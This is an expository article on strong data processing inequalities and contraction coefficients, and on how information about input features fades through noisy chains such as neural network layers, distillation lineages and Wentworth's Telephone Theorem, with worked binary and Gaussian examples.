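# Strong data processing inequalities and the loss of information through the layers of deep networks

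## Mutual information, layers as a chain, and what it means for a feature to persist

A strong data processing inequality is a theorem in information theory that sets a minimum on how much information a signal loses about its source each time it passes through a noisy step. In *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, Polyanskiy and Wu (2015) trace the main example to Ahlswede and Gács in the 1970s and list later uses in studying circuits with noisy gates, data compression, and how privacy constraints limit statistical inference. Nearly all of these uses are proofs that a task is impossible because too little information can get through.

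A deep neural network, the kind of program behind image classifiers and chatbots, also sends a signal through many steps. It passes a picture or a piece of text through dozens of layers to produce a label or a guess at the next word. Along the way it may discard details such as the colour of the background or the author's spelling mistakes. Which facts about the input remain at the end, and could anyone have predicted them from the theory of noisy signals?

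### Entropy and mutual information

"Still there" needs a measure, and the usual one starts from uncertainty. The entropy of a random quantity A is

H(A) = Σ p(a) log₂ (1/p(a)),

where the sum runs over the possible values and the unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has 0. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, their textbook, illustrate the formula with a game of twenty questions. The unknown letter is *a* with probability 1/2, *b* with probability 1/4, and *c* or *d* with probability 1/8 each. A player who asks about *a*, then *b*, then *c* needs 1.75 questions on average, and 1.75 bits is also the entropy.

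The conditional entropy H(A|B) is the uncertainty about A that remains, on average, once B is known. Mutual information is the difference:

I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B).

Let A be a fair bit and B a copy of it that is flipped with probability δ. Given either value of B, A differs from it with probability δ, so the remaining uncertainty about A is h(δ), the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability δ. The mutual information is therefore I(A;B) = 1 − h(δ). B carries the whole bit at δ = 0, about half a bit at δ = 0.11, and nothing at δ = 1/2. At δ = 1 it carries the whole bit again, because inverting B recovers A. Any one-to-one relabelling of B likewise leaves the mutual information unchanged, so mutual information does not depend on the form in which a signal encodes a fact.

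Fano's inequality, which Tulsiani (2025) proves in *Information and Coding Theory*, converts mutual information into a lower bound on the error rate. If someone guesses a fair bit A from B and errs with probability p, then h(p) ≥ 1 − I(A;B). With half a bit left, any guesser will be wrong at least about 11% of the time, regardless of computing power.

Mutual information does not measure importance, though. A fact can contribute no more mutual information than its entropy, and a fact that holds for one input in a hundred has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. A network could lose this fact entirely and the total would barely change, even if no other fact mattered.

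### Networks and lineages as chains

A channel gives the probability of each output for each input. Examples in the lecture notes *Information measures* (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2016) include a channel that adds independent noise and a deterministic function, which is a channel with no noise. Three quantities form a Markov chain, A → B → C, when C depends on A only through B, so once B is known, also knowing A does not help predict C.

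In the simplest design, a layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum, for instance replacing negative values by zero. Training sets the weights. The list of numbers that comes out for a given input is that layer's representation of the input. With Y for the label, X for the input and T₁ to T_L for the successive representations, the network is a chain:

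Y → X → T₁ → T₂ → … → T_L.

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, treated the layers this way to study the information bottleneck, the idea that a good representation keeps what predicts the target and discards the rest of the input. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) set up the same chain, with Y as the features of the objects in a scene. The first arrow requires only that the layers depend on Y only through X, not that labels cause inputs, so Y can be any fact about the input.

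Most language models are transformers, and treating their layers as a chain takes more care. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describe the design in the same way. The model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, called the embedding. Attention layers, which move information between token positions, then alternate with layers called MLPs. Each layer adds its output to the vector at each position instead of replacing it, so this running vector, the residual stream, is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far. Elhage and colleagues note that whatever one layer has added therefore stays there unless another layer actively deletes it.

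If T is the residual stream at one layer, the stream at the next layer is T + g(T). This depends only on T, so the residual stream is a Markov chain. Addition can still lose information. If g(T) contains the negative of some coordinate of T, that coordinate becomes zero and its content may be lost. The chain property requires T to be the whole stream, at every token position. The vectors at a single position do not form a chain on their own, because attention can bring in information from elsewhere in the text, so the information at that position can increase with depth. Layer outputs taken without the running sum do not form a chain either, and their information can also increase, because information can bypass a layer's output through the sum.

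Chains also run from model to model. In distillation, engineers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If the student then supplies the training data for a third model, and so on, the result is a lineage:

M₀ → D₁ → M₁ → D₂ → M₂ → …,

with M for models and D for datasets. Noise has an obvious way in here, since a language model usually draws its outputs at random and the student sees only finitely many of them. The Markov property, on the other hand, depends on what the engineers do. If they mix some of the first teacher's data into every later dataset, that data has a path around the models in between.

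### The data processing inequality

By the ordinary data processing inequality, I(A;C) ≤ I(A;B) for any Markov chain A → B → C, so processing B into C cannot add information about A.

The proof uses the chain rule for mutual information. What B and C together reveal about A equals what B reveals plus what C adds once B is known, and one may equally count in the other order:

I(A;B,C) = I(A;B) + I(A;C|B) = I(A;C) + I(A;B|C).

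In a Markov chain C adds nothing once B is known, so I(A;C|B) = 0 and

I(A;B) = I(A;C) + I(A;B|C).

The last term cannot be negative, which proves the inequality. It also equals the amount lost, which is the information B still provides about A once C is known.

Equality therefore holds when that term is zero, meaning that A → C → B is also a Markov chain. A one-to-one processing step meets this condition for every source, because B can be recomputed from C. A step that discards much of B can still meet it for a particular source. In Tulsiani's exercise, a coin with one of two possible biases is tossed many times, and only the number of heads is recorded. This count loses the order of the tosses but keeps all the information the full record had about the coin's bias. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. So a network can lose much of the information about its input without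 losing any about a given feature.

Applied along the layers, the theorem gives

I(Y;X) ≥ I(Y;T₁) ≥ I(Y;T₂) ≥ … ≥ I(Y;T_L).

*Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) states that information about the label lost in one layer cannot be recovered in higher ones. This is true, but it predicts almost nothing. Suppose the input consists of one bit for colour and one for shape. A network could copy both bits through fifty layers, erase colour at the first layer and keep shape, or keep colour and erase shape at the fiftieth. All three networks satisfy every inequality in the chain. The theorem implies that information cannot increase from one layer to the next, but it doesn't determine how quickly information is lost or which features are lost.

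The strong data processing inequality gives a minimum rate of loss. Polyanskiy and Wu explain in their textbook that many noisy channels have a contraction coefficient η below 1, which depends only on the channel. The mutual information between any source and the channel's output is at most η times the mutual information between that source and the channel's input. Because η is the maximum fraction over all sources, information about a particular feature may fade faster than η requires. A theory of which features survive would have to be based on these differences.

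The strong inequality reduces to the ordinary one for any deterministic layer whose output is not constant. If we choose the layer's output as the source, the layer preserves all the information about that source, so η = 1. The strong inequality therefore gives no tighter bound for a trained network that always computes the same output from the same input, unless we can identify where noise enters.

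### Information that a decoder can use

A second limitation of mutual information here is that it ignores how information is encoded. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with encryption in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Someone with the public key and unlimited computing power can recover the plain text from an encrypted message, so the two have the same mutual information with any fact one might want to predict. But the encrypted message is nearly useless to a reader with limited computing power.

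Their remedy is to fix in advance a family V of permitted decoders. Each decoder in V takes a representation T and returns a probability for each value of Y. Let H_V(Y|T) be the lowest average surprise, −log₂ of the probability given to the true value, that any decoder in V achieves, and let H_V(Y) be the lowest it can achieve without seeing T. The usable information, or V-information, is

I_V(T → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T).

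The definition always allows a decoder to ignore T, which keeps usable information from going negative. Usable information equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible decoder, but it can be far less with a smaller V.

The smallest interesting case has two coordinates. Let *a* and *b* be independent fair bits, let T = (*a*, *b*), and let Y be their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. T determines Y, so I(Y;T) = 1 bit. But Y is 1 half of the time when *a* = 0 and half of the time when *a* = 1, and likewise for *b*. Neither coordinate has any correlation with Y, and the best linear prediction is the constant 1/2. For linear decoders with a fixed Gaussian error, Xu and colleagues show that V-information is the share of variance explained, R², times the variance of Y. Here that is zero. The bit is present, in full, and a linear decoder gets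 nothing. (It depends a little on the scoring. The crude linear rule "answer 1 unless both bits are 0" is right in three cases out of four, so accuracy above chance and usable information in this sense are not the same thing.)

Now let a layer add a third coordinate, the product *ab*. Since *a* + *b* − 2*ab* equals the XOR in all four cases, a linear decoder can read Y perfectly. The mutual information stays at 1 bit, while the usable information rises from zero to the maximum. Xu and colleagues describe such an increase as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) argues that there is no violation because processing only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is about terminology, since the inequality still holds for mutual information but doesn't apply to usable information, which is a different quantity.

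Usable information is also much easier to measure. Mutual information between high-dimensional vectors is notoriously difficult to estimate, whereas researchers can estimate V-information by training a decoder, called a probe, and checking its loss. Belinkov (2021) describes the procedure in *Probing Classifiers*. Researchers run a trained model on a set of inputs, record the representation at some layer, and train a separate small classifier to predict a property of the input from it. For example, the model might judge whether a text is favourable or unfavourable, and the probe might predict parts of speech. Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Belinkov reports that some advocate linear probes, while Pimentel and colleagues argue for the most complex probe available because it gives the best estimate of the information. Much of this disagreement seems to be about whether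 to estimate usable or total information.

### Present, decodable, used

"The feature survives to layer 40" can therefore mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

A feature is *present* at a layer if the representation has mutual information with it, however that information is encoded. The data processing inequalities apply only to this sense of presence. Mutual information with the feature cannot increase along the chain, so if the final output carries half a bit about Y, every earlier state must have carried at least that much.

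A feature is *decodable* if a simple probe can read it, meaning that its usable information is well above zero for some modest family of probes, such as linear decoders. A decodable feature is present, but a feature can be present without being decodable. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information and low usable information. The XOR is an example. It also shows that decodability can rise with depth, so a probe can fail at layer 5 and succeed at layer 20 without the network having created any information.

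A feature is *used* if the model's behaviour depends on it. Probes cannot show whether a feature is used because, as Belinkov stresses, the probe and the model are trained separately and the probe's success shows only a correlation. The direct test is to alter the part of the representation that encodes the feature and see whether the output changes.

A network may use a feature that a linear probe can't decode, or ignore one that it can. Suppose a network's task is to output the XOR of *a* and *b*, and an early layer holds *a* and *b* as separate coordinates. A linear probe for the XOR gets no usable information from that layer, although everything the network does later depends on the XOR. Now suppose the task is to output *a* alone, and *b* has its own coordinate until the last layer drops it. A probe reads *b* without error at every earlier layer, but flipping *b* doesn't change the output.

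## How fast a noisy chain loses information

The contraction coefficient of a channel with input X and output Y is

η = sup I(U;Y) / I(U;X).

The supremum, or least upper bound, runs over every source U for which U → X → Y is a Markov chain and I(U;X) is positive and finite. U may be X itself, a property of X, or something that influenced X.

The easiest case is the erasure channel, which delivers its input with probability 1 − α and otherwise outputs a blank. Calmon, Polyanskiy and Wu (2015) note in *Strong Data Processing Inequalities for Input Constrained Additive Noise Channels* that this channel satisfies I(U;Y) = (1 − α) I(U;X) for every source. So η = 1 − α, and information about every feature shrinks by the same factor, unlike in most channels.

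Coefficients multiply along a chain. Let W be the original message and consider

W → X₁ → Y₁ → X₂ → Y₂ → … → Xₙ → Yₙ,

where noise acts between each Xⱼ and Yⱼ, and any processing at all may turn Yⱼ into Xⱼ₊₁. The definition of η, with W as the source, gives I(W;Yₙ) ≤ ηₙ I(W;Xₙ). The ordinary data processing inequality gives I(W;Xₙ) ≤ I(W;Yₙ₋₁). Alternating the two back to the start yields

I(W;Yₙ) ≤ η₁η₂…ηₙ I(W;X₁),

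which is at most ηⁿ H(W) when all the channels are the same. With η = 0.9, fifty steps leave at most 0.5% of the information, and no processing between the steps can improve on that.

The supremum above also runs over all distributions of the input X. If we fix that distribution as P and take the supremum only over sources consistent with it, we get a second coefficient, η(P), which is never larger than η and can be much smaller. The multiplication rule also holds for η(P), provided each step's coefficient uses the distribution of that step's input.

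### Dobrushin's coefficient and its relatives

A supremum over all possible sources looks hard to compute. Dobrushin had found an easier quantity in 1956, while studying when random processes forget their starting point. It uses the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Dobrushin's coefficient η_TV is the largest fraction of this distance that can remain after two input distributions pass through the channel. Dobrushin proved that it is enough to compare single inputs. In the form that Makur and Zheng (2015) give in *Linear Bounds between Contraction Coefficients for f-Divergences*,

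η_TV = 1 − min Σ_y min{P(y|x), P(y|x′)},

where the outer minimum runs over pairs of inputs x and x′. The sum measures how much their output distributions overlap. If every two inputs share at least a tenth of their output probability, η_TV is at most 0.9.

The coefficient η for mutual information goes back to Ahlswede and Gács (1976), who studied how sets of long sequences spread under noise in *Spreading of Sets in Product Spaces and Hypercontraction of the Markov Operator*. It has an equivalent definition in terms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q), another measure of how far apart two distributions are. η is the largest fraction of that divergence that can survive the channel. A third coefficient, η_χ², does the same for the χ²-divergence, Σ (P − Q)²/Q. The survey by Polyanskiy and Wu collects the relations between them:

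η_χ² = η ≤ η_TV.

The inequality is usually strict, but η equals 1 exactly when η_TV does. For a fixed input distribution, the equality weakens to η_χ²(P) ≤ η(P). *Contraction and Statistical Inference under Privacy for Uniformly Bounded Distributions* (2026) uses the same two bounds, Dobrushin's upper bound and the χ² lower bound, to study how much a statistician can learn from data that each person has randomised before sharing it.

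Computing η is easier than it looks, because Ordentlich and Polyanskiy (2020) proved in *Strong Data Processing Constant is Achieved by Binary Inputs* that one need only consider distributions on two inputs at a time. In a short proof, they take any pair P and Q, hold the ratio P/Q fixed, and vary Q. The output divergence is then a convex function of Q, while the input divergence is linear. The output divergence minus any multiple of the input divergence is therefore convex, so it is largest at a corner of the set of permitted Q. One linear constraint cuts that set out of all the probability distributions, so each corner puts weight on at most two inputs. A channel with thousands of possible inputs therefore has, roughly speaking, the η of its most distinguishable pair, even if a typical source almost never uses those two inputs.

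### Fifty noisy copies of a bit

The binary symmetric channel flips a bit with probability δ. Its coefficients are η = (1 − 2δ)² and η_TV = |1 − 2δ|.

The square arises because two fair bits with a small correlation *r* have mutual information of approximately *r*²/(2 ln 2), or 0.72*r*² bits. With bits written as +1 or −1, the correlation between a channel's input and output is 1 − 2δ, and correlations multiply along a chain of such channels. Each step therefore multiplies *r* by 1 − 2δ and, when *r* is small, multiplies the information by approximately (1 − 2δ)².

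If a fair bit is copied fifty times in sequence with flip probability δ = 0.01, each step has η = 0.98² = 0.9604. The final copy therefore retains at most 0.9604⁵⁰ ≈ 0.13 bits of information about the original bit.

This chain can be solved exactly. Fifty possible flips are equivalent to one possible flip with probability (1 − 0.98⁵⁰)/2 = 0.318, and 1 − h(0.318) is about 0.10 bits, so the bound is a third too high. Most of the discrepancy arises early. The first step leaves 0.92 of the original bit, a loss of 8%, while η guarantees a loss of only 4%. As the signal weakens, the loss per step approaches 4%.

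Calmon and colleagues capture this with a function F(t), the most information that can come out of the channel when at most t bits about the source go in. For the binary symmetric channel,

F(t) = 1 − h(δ ∗ h⁻¹(1 − t)), where p ∗ q = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

Applying F fifty times to one bit gives the exact answer. For any channel, the ratio F(t)/t never rises as t grows, and its limit at t = 0 is η. The coefficient η therefore describes faint signals, and strong ones may lose a larger fraction of their information.

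Dobrushin's coefficient gives a much weaker bound on the information here, 0.98⁵⁰ or about 0.364 bits. But 0.98⁵⁰ is also the exact total variation distance between the final distributions that result from an initial 0 and an initial 1. The best guess about the original bit is therefore right 68% of the time, a noticeable edge over chance even though only a tenth of a bit of information remains.

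### Why features fade at different rates

A single bit has only one feature to lose, but when an input has more than two possible values, noise can erase some of its features while barely affecting others. A decomposition from the 1930s and 1940s shows which features are erased and which are preserved.

Let f(X) be any numerical function of the input X, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The estimate of f(X) from the output Y with the least mean squared error is the conditional expectation E[f(X)|Y]. The variance of this estimate is the share of f(X)'s variance that can be recovered from Y. For a copied bit, this share is (1 − 2δ)².

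The maximal correlation ρ between X and Y is the largest correlation that any function of X can have with any function of Y. *On Maximal Correlation, Hypercontractivity, and the Data Processing Inequality* (Anantharam, Gohari and colleagues, 2013) reviews Rényi's equivalent formula, in which ρ² is the largest recoverable share that any function f(X) can have. ρ² also equals η_χ²(P), the χ² coefficient for the given input distribution.

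The other features come from the same calculation. Huang, Makur and colleagues (2019) set it out in *On Universal Features for High-Dimensional Learning and Inference*. Form the matrix

B(x,y) = P(x,y) / √(P(x)P(y))

and compute its singular values, 1 = σ₀ ≥ σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which are the factors by which a matrix stretches or shrinks its own special directions. Each σᵢ comes with a function fᵢ of the input and a function gᵢ of the output such that

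E[fᵢ(X)|Y=y] = σᵢ gᵢ(y).

The pair for σ₀ is constant and carries no information. The second-largest singular value, σ₁, is the maximal correlation. The functions fᵢ are uncorrelated with one another, and any feature of a finite input is a weighted sum of them and any functions that the channel erases completely. The singular values rank the functions fᵢ by how much of each the observer can recover, which is a share σ₁² of f₁, a smaller or equal share σ₂² of f₂, and so on.

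The best constant for mutual information can be larger than ρ². Anantharam and colleagues showed this with a counterexample to Erkip and Cover's 1998 claim that I(U;Y) ≤ ρ² I(U;X), which others had relied on. In the counterexample, X is a fair bit, and the channel erases one of its values more often than the other. Here ρ² = 0.6, but for a suitable U, I(U;Y) is 61.08% of I(U;X). The correct constant is η(P), which is about 0.6315 in this case. Anantharam and colleagues brought the ratio I(U;Y)/I(U;X) closer to this value by making U = 1 both rarer and a more reliable sign of one value of X.

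The gap matters less for long chains that repeat the same step. George, Zheng and Bansal (2024) proved in *Divergence Inequalities with Applications in Ergodic Theory* that the χ² coefficient at the given input distribution governs how fast such a chain converges under many measures of divergence.

### A four-symbol example

Let the input be one of four objects, each equally likely: a red circle, a red square, a blue circle or a blue square. At each step the colour flips with probability 0.01 and the shape flips, independently, with probability 0.1.

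The three non-trivial functions are colour, shape, and whether the two "match" (the exclusive or, with red and circle both written as 0). Their singular values are 0.98, 0.8 and 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.784. The last is the smallest because flipping either the colour or the shape changes whether they match. Since every step has the same noise and the distribution stays uniform, the same three functions apply at every step, and each function's correlation over the whole chain is the product of its correlations at each step.

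| Feature | Singular value per step | Bits left after 1 step | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.098 |
| Shape | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.0083 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Match | 0.784 | 0.51 | 0.0056 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |

All three begin with exactly one bit. For this uniform input, the coefficient η(P) is 0.9604, the square of colour's singular value, which is accurate for colour but far too high for shape. Based on η(P) alone, up to 0.13 bits about the shape might survive fifty steps.

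Most features are mixtures. For example, "the object is a red circle", which is true of a quarter of the inputs, is an equal-weight sum of colour, shape and match, up to a constant. After ten steps, an observer who sees a red circle should assign probability 0.50 to the object having started as a red circle. The probability is 0.41 for a red square, 0.05 for a blue circle and 0.04 for a blue square. These probabilities depend heavily on colour and only slightly on shape, and colour accounts for about 97% of the variance that the observer can still explain.

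In this example, the noise preserves colour better than shape, whether or not colour is needed. But the multiplication rule allows processing between the steps, so an encoder can change which feature each bit carries. Suppose it swaps the two bits before the first step, so that the red–blue bit now stands for shape and the circle–square bit stands for colour. Shape then shrinks by a factor of 0.98 per step and colour by a factor of 0.8. If the arrangement changes at each step, the special functions of one step may not match those of the next, and we can no longer calculate how much of a feature survives by raising a single number to a power.

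### When something passes through intact

If the colour never flips and the rest of the example stays the same, colour has a singular value of 1 and keeps its full bit after any number of steps. Shape and match still fade, each with a singular value of 0.8. The whole channel has η = 1, although in the long run it destroys one of the input's two bits.

For any channel with finitely many inputs and outputs, Ahlswede and Gács found that η(P) is below 1 exactly when a certain graph is connected, meaning that one can travel between any two of its points along its lines. The graph has the possible inputs on one side and the outputs on the other, and a line joins x to y whenever the input x occurs and can produce y. In the example with fixed colour, the graph splits into a red piece and a blue piece.

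If the graph has several pieces, the label of the piece is a function of X and also of Y, so taking it as the source U gives a ratio of 1. Conversely, suppose that the graph is connected and σ₁ = 1. Then some f(X) and g(Y), each scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, have a correlation of 1, so they are equal whenever x and y occur together. The values therefore match at the two ends of every line and, because the graph is connected, f is constant, which contradicts its variance of 1. So σ₁ is below 1 for a connected graph, and Ahlswede and Gács proved that η(P) is then also below 1.

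The label of the piece is the Gács–Körner common part of X and Y. Suppose one person sees a long run of independent X's, another sees the corresponding Y's, and each must produce a bit that is not nearly constant, without communicating. Witsenhausen showed that their probability of agreement can approach 1 only if the maximal correlation ρ of X and Y is exactly 1, so even at ρ = 0.99 an unlimited supply of pairs is not enough. *A Unified Approach to Quantum Contraction and Correlation Coefficients* (2025) expresses the condition in terms of extracting a perfectly shared bit by processing each variable separately.

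This all-or-nothing criterion concerns the limit, and it can mislead about a chain of fifty steps. Suppose the colour flips with probability one in a million. The graph is now connected, so the colour must eventually vanish, but after fifty steps more than 99.9% of its bit is still there. The bound does not fall to half a bit until about 173,000 steps. (The Telephone Theorem, which the next section examines, is about the endless chain.)

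The criterion also depends on which inputs occur. Suppose four symbols are arranged in a ring, and each step either leaves a symbol alone or moves it one place clockwise, with equal probability. If all four symbols occur, the graph is connected and η(P) < 1. But two opposite symbols never lead to the same output in one step, so a source that uses only those two loses nothing, and η = 1 for the channel. If the steps are repeated without any processing between them, the two symbols can reach a common output after two steps, and information about the starting symbol is gradually lost. If a relay instead identifies the original symbol after each step and restores it before the next, one bit survives forever. The bound ηⁿ equals 1 in both cases, so it cannot show how the processing between steps affects the loss.

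### Real-valued signals in Gaussian noise

For real-valued signals with added noise, Calmon and colleagues give a condition that plays the same role as the connected graph. They proved that, when the signal's average size is limited, information is always lost if and only if every shifted copy of the noise overlaps the original. Noise that is uniform between 0 and 1 violates this condition because shifting it by 1 removes the overlap, so if X is 0 or 1, the sum of X and the noise reveals X perfectly. Gaussian noise satisfies the condition because its bell curve extends everywhere.

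How much is lost depends on how large the signal may be. Let Y = X + Z, where Z is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose first that the signal obeys a peak limit, |X| ≤ A. The hardest inputs to confuse are then A and −A. The total variation distance between their output distributions is 1 − 2Q(A), where Q(A) is the probability that Z exceeds A, so

η ≤ η_TV = 1 − 2Q(A) < 1.

Information therefore decays exponentially. For A = 1, the bound on the coefficient is 0.68, and at most five billionths of the information remains after fifty steps. For A = 2, the bound is 0.954, which leaves at most 10%. For A = 3, it is 0.997, which leaves at most 87%. A modest increase in amplitude relative to the noise thus reduces the guaranteed loss from nearly everything to very little. Spreading the signal over more coordinates has a similar effect, and a later section covers this kind of redundancy.

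Engineers often limit the average power instead, requiring only that E[X²] ≤ E. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Dissipation of information in channels with input constraints*, showed that η is then exactly 1, but that the information still vanishes.

The coefficient is 1 because a limit on average power allows rare large signals. Let X equal *a* with probability 1/*a*² and 0 otherwise, so that the average power is 1 for every *a*. A receiver that guesses *a* when Y exceeds *a*/2, and 0 otherwise, errs with probability Q(*a*/2). At *a* = 10, the signal is nonzero 1% of the time and carries 0.08 bits. The error probability is about three in ten million, and by Fano's inequality the channel loses less than 0.01% of those bits. A signal that is always +1 or −1 has the same average power, but a receiver that guesses from the sign of Y is wrong 16% of the time.

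As *a* grows, the surviving fraction approaches 1, so no coefficient below 1 can hold for every source. But the information sent also approaches 0. A signal that carries a fixed amount of information cannot consist entirely of very rare events, so it must lose some information at each step.

The loss shrinks extremely fast as the information falls. Calmon and colleagues found that when t units of information go in, the smallest possible loss is about

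exp(−(γ/t) log(1/t)),

where γ is the ratio of signal power to noise power. This determines the long-run rate. The number of steps the chain can spend near level t is roughly one divided by the loss per step, or exp((γ/t) log(1/t)). Setting this equal to n and taking logarithms gives log n ≈ (γ/t) log(1/t), and solving for t gives a quantity proportional to

log log n / log n.

Polyanskiy and Wu proved by a different argument, using total variation, that I(W;Yₙ) is at most a constant times this quantity, whatever the relays between the steps do. The decay is faster under limits that penalise large signals more heavily. In total variation, their bound falls as 1/log n under an average power limit and as 1/(log n)² under a limit on the signal's average fourth power.

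They also constructed relays that achieve the slow rate. For a chain of n steps, the first relay sends a pulse of height 4√(log n) if the message W, a Gaussian number, exceeds a high threshold, and 0 otherwise. Every later relay sends a clean pulse if the signal it receives is above half the pulse height, and a clean 0 otherwise. The threshold makes pulses rare enough to keep the average power below 2, and for long chains the probability that any relay makes a mistake is at most 1/n. A chain of fifty steps uses a pulse of height 7.9, sent about once in 63 messages, and carries 0.12 bits. A chain of a million steps uses a pulse of height 14.9, sent about once in 221 messages, and still carries 0.04 bits.

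The thresholds are essential. If each relay only rescales what it receives, the signal stays Gaussian at every step, and for a Gaussian input of power E the coefficient η(P) is E/(1 + E). With an average power of 2, the chain loses at least a third of the remaining information at every step, which leaves less than a hundred-millionth of a bit after fifty steps. A linear relay passes on the accumulated noise along with the signal, whereas a relay with a threshold removes most of the noise before more is added.

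The drawback is that almost every feature of W is lost after the first relay. In the fifty-step chain, the last receiver can determine only whether W was more than about 2.1 standard deviations above its mean. The design uses the whole power budget to signal whether this one rare event occurred, and the designer must know the length of the chain to choose the threshold.

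## The claim that only perfectly conserved information travels far

In the children's game of telephone, players whisper a sentence down a line and the last player says aloud what they heard. The words are usually wrong, though the sentence may be about as long as the original. In 2021 John Wentworth, an AI alignment theorist, named the Telephone Theorem after the game. According to his summary, endless chains either conserve information perfectly or lose it completely in the long run.

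Call the first message M₀ and let M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → … be a Markov chain that never ends. According to the theorem, the mutual information I(M₀;Mₙ) falls to a limit, which may be zero. Whatever remains in the limit depends only on quantities that adjacent messages share, meaning that

f(Mₙ) = g(Mₙ₊₁)

with probability 1 for some functions f and g. Wentworth calls this equation a deterministic constraint. If every player gets the number of words right, for example, a listener a million players down the line still knows how many words the first message had. In the formal statement that Wentworth gives in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Project Update*, the functions may differ from step to step, and in the limit Mₙ reveals nothing about M₀ beyond the value of the shared quantity.

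### Why the theorem holds

The first half of the proof needs only the ordinary data processing inequality. I(M₀;Mₙ) never rises as n grows and never drops below zero, so if it starts out finite it must approach a limit. The total loss across all steps cannot exceed the starting amount, so the loss at successive steps must shrink towards zero. If the chain starts with one bit about some feature, fewer than ten steps can lose more than 0.1 bits each, and fewer than a hundred can lose more than 0.01 bits each.

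For the second half, take a step that loses nothing. By the condition for equality in the data processing inequality, neither message then adds anything about M₀ for someone who has the other, so

P(M₀|Mₙ) = P(M₀|Mₙ,Mₙ₊₁) = P(M₀|Mₙ₊₁)

for every pair of messages that can occur together. Let f(Mₙ) be the whole list of probabilities that Mₙ implies for M₀, known as the posterior distribution, and let g(Mₙ₊₁) be the same list for Mₙ₊₁. Then f(Mₙ) = g(Mₙ₊₁), which is the constraint. It contains everything Mₙ reveals about M₀, since anyone who already has the right probabilities for M₀ gains nothing more from Mₙ. The converse also holds. If two messages share a quantity, and each tells us about M₀ only through that quantity, the step between them loses nothing. (In the terms of the previous section, the shared quantity is a function of the common part of the two messages.)

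Late steps in a real chain still lose a little information, so an argument that assumes no loss does not quite apply to them. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), by Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, closes this gap with a formal proof that the posteriors converge as n grows. The information lost between two messages equals the average KL divergence between the posteriors they imply, so a small loss means the posteriors are close. By a standard inequality, a step that loses 0.01 bits shifts the probability of any event about M₀ by at most 0.06 on average.

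### A toaster and a box of gas

Wentworth is interested in physical systems, where influences pass from neighbour to neighbour. For example, someone might want to estimate a toaster's temperature from the air some distance away. The air around the toaster can be divided into nested shells, each separating everything inside it from everything outside. Each shell is a Markov blanket, meaning that the inside and the outside are independent given the shell's state. The successive shells are the messages. The air is cooler further out, but if the cooling is predictable, the observer can correct for it and no information is lost. Random air currents do destroy information.

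In the second example, the messages are snapshots of all the molecules in a sealed box of gas. Collisions amplify any uncertainty about the molecules so quickly that knowing the starting velocity of one of them soon doesn't help an observer predict anything. But energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box stay the same from one snapshot to the next, so they satisfy the constraint at every step. Together they are equivalent to temperature, density and pressure, the variables physicists already use to describe a gas.

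This agreement is the theorem's main appeal, but it depends on a source of uncertainty. A deterministic and reversible model of the gas would never lose mutual information, because one could in principle run it backwards. In Wentworth's account, quantum uncertainty supplies the noise, which the collisions amplify.

### Constraints that become exact only in the limit

Wentworth also describes an exception. Someone cuts two new pieces of string to match the length of an original piece, then throws the original away. Each cut adds an independent error with mean 0 and variance σ². They then cut two copies of each new piece, throw away the pieces they copied, and continue in the same way.

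Layer n has 2ⁿ strings, and their average length is the best estimate of the original length. The errors made at layer k contribute σ²/2ᵏ to the variance of that average, because 2ᵏ independent errors partly cancel. The total is

σ²(1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ⁿ) = σ²(1 − 2⁻ⁿ),

which never exceeds σ². If the original length is itself Gaussian with variance σ², the first layer has 0.79 bits about it, the tenth has 0.5004, and the limit is 0.5. A chain that copied one string at a time would have accumulated a variance of 50σ² after fifty steps and would retain 0.014 bits.

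No two adjacent layers share an exact quantity, because every cut adds noise. The averages of layers n and n + 1 differ by an error of variance σ²/2ⁿ⁺¹, so they become equal only in the limit. The drawback is that the width doubles with each layer, so the tenth has 1,024 strings and the fiftieth has about 10¹⁵.

Information can also survive without doubling, in a single bit, if the noise shrinks fast enough. Suppose step n flips the bit with probability 1/(8n²), so that the first step flips it 12.5% of the time and the tenth 0.125% of the time. Every step loses some information, but the correlation with the original bit approaches 2/π, or 0.64, and the information levels off at 0.32 bits. If the flip probability is 1/(8n) instead, it still shrinks to zero, but too slowly for any information to survive. In general, some information remains if the fractions lost at each step add up to a finite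 total and no single step loses everything.

The claim that information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost is misleading when applied to individual steps. In an appendix, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, Jenner and colleagues observe that the probability that fₙ(Mₙ) exactly equals fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) can be zero at every n, even though the chain transmits information forever. They add that Wentworth discussed this exception at length but that some later summaries of the theorem omit it.

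### From distant information to useful concepts

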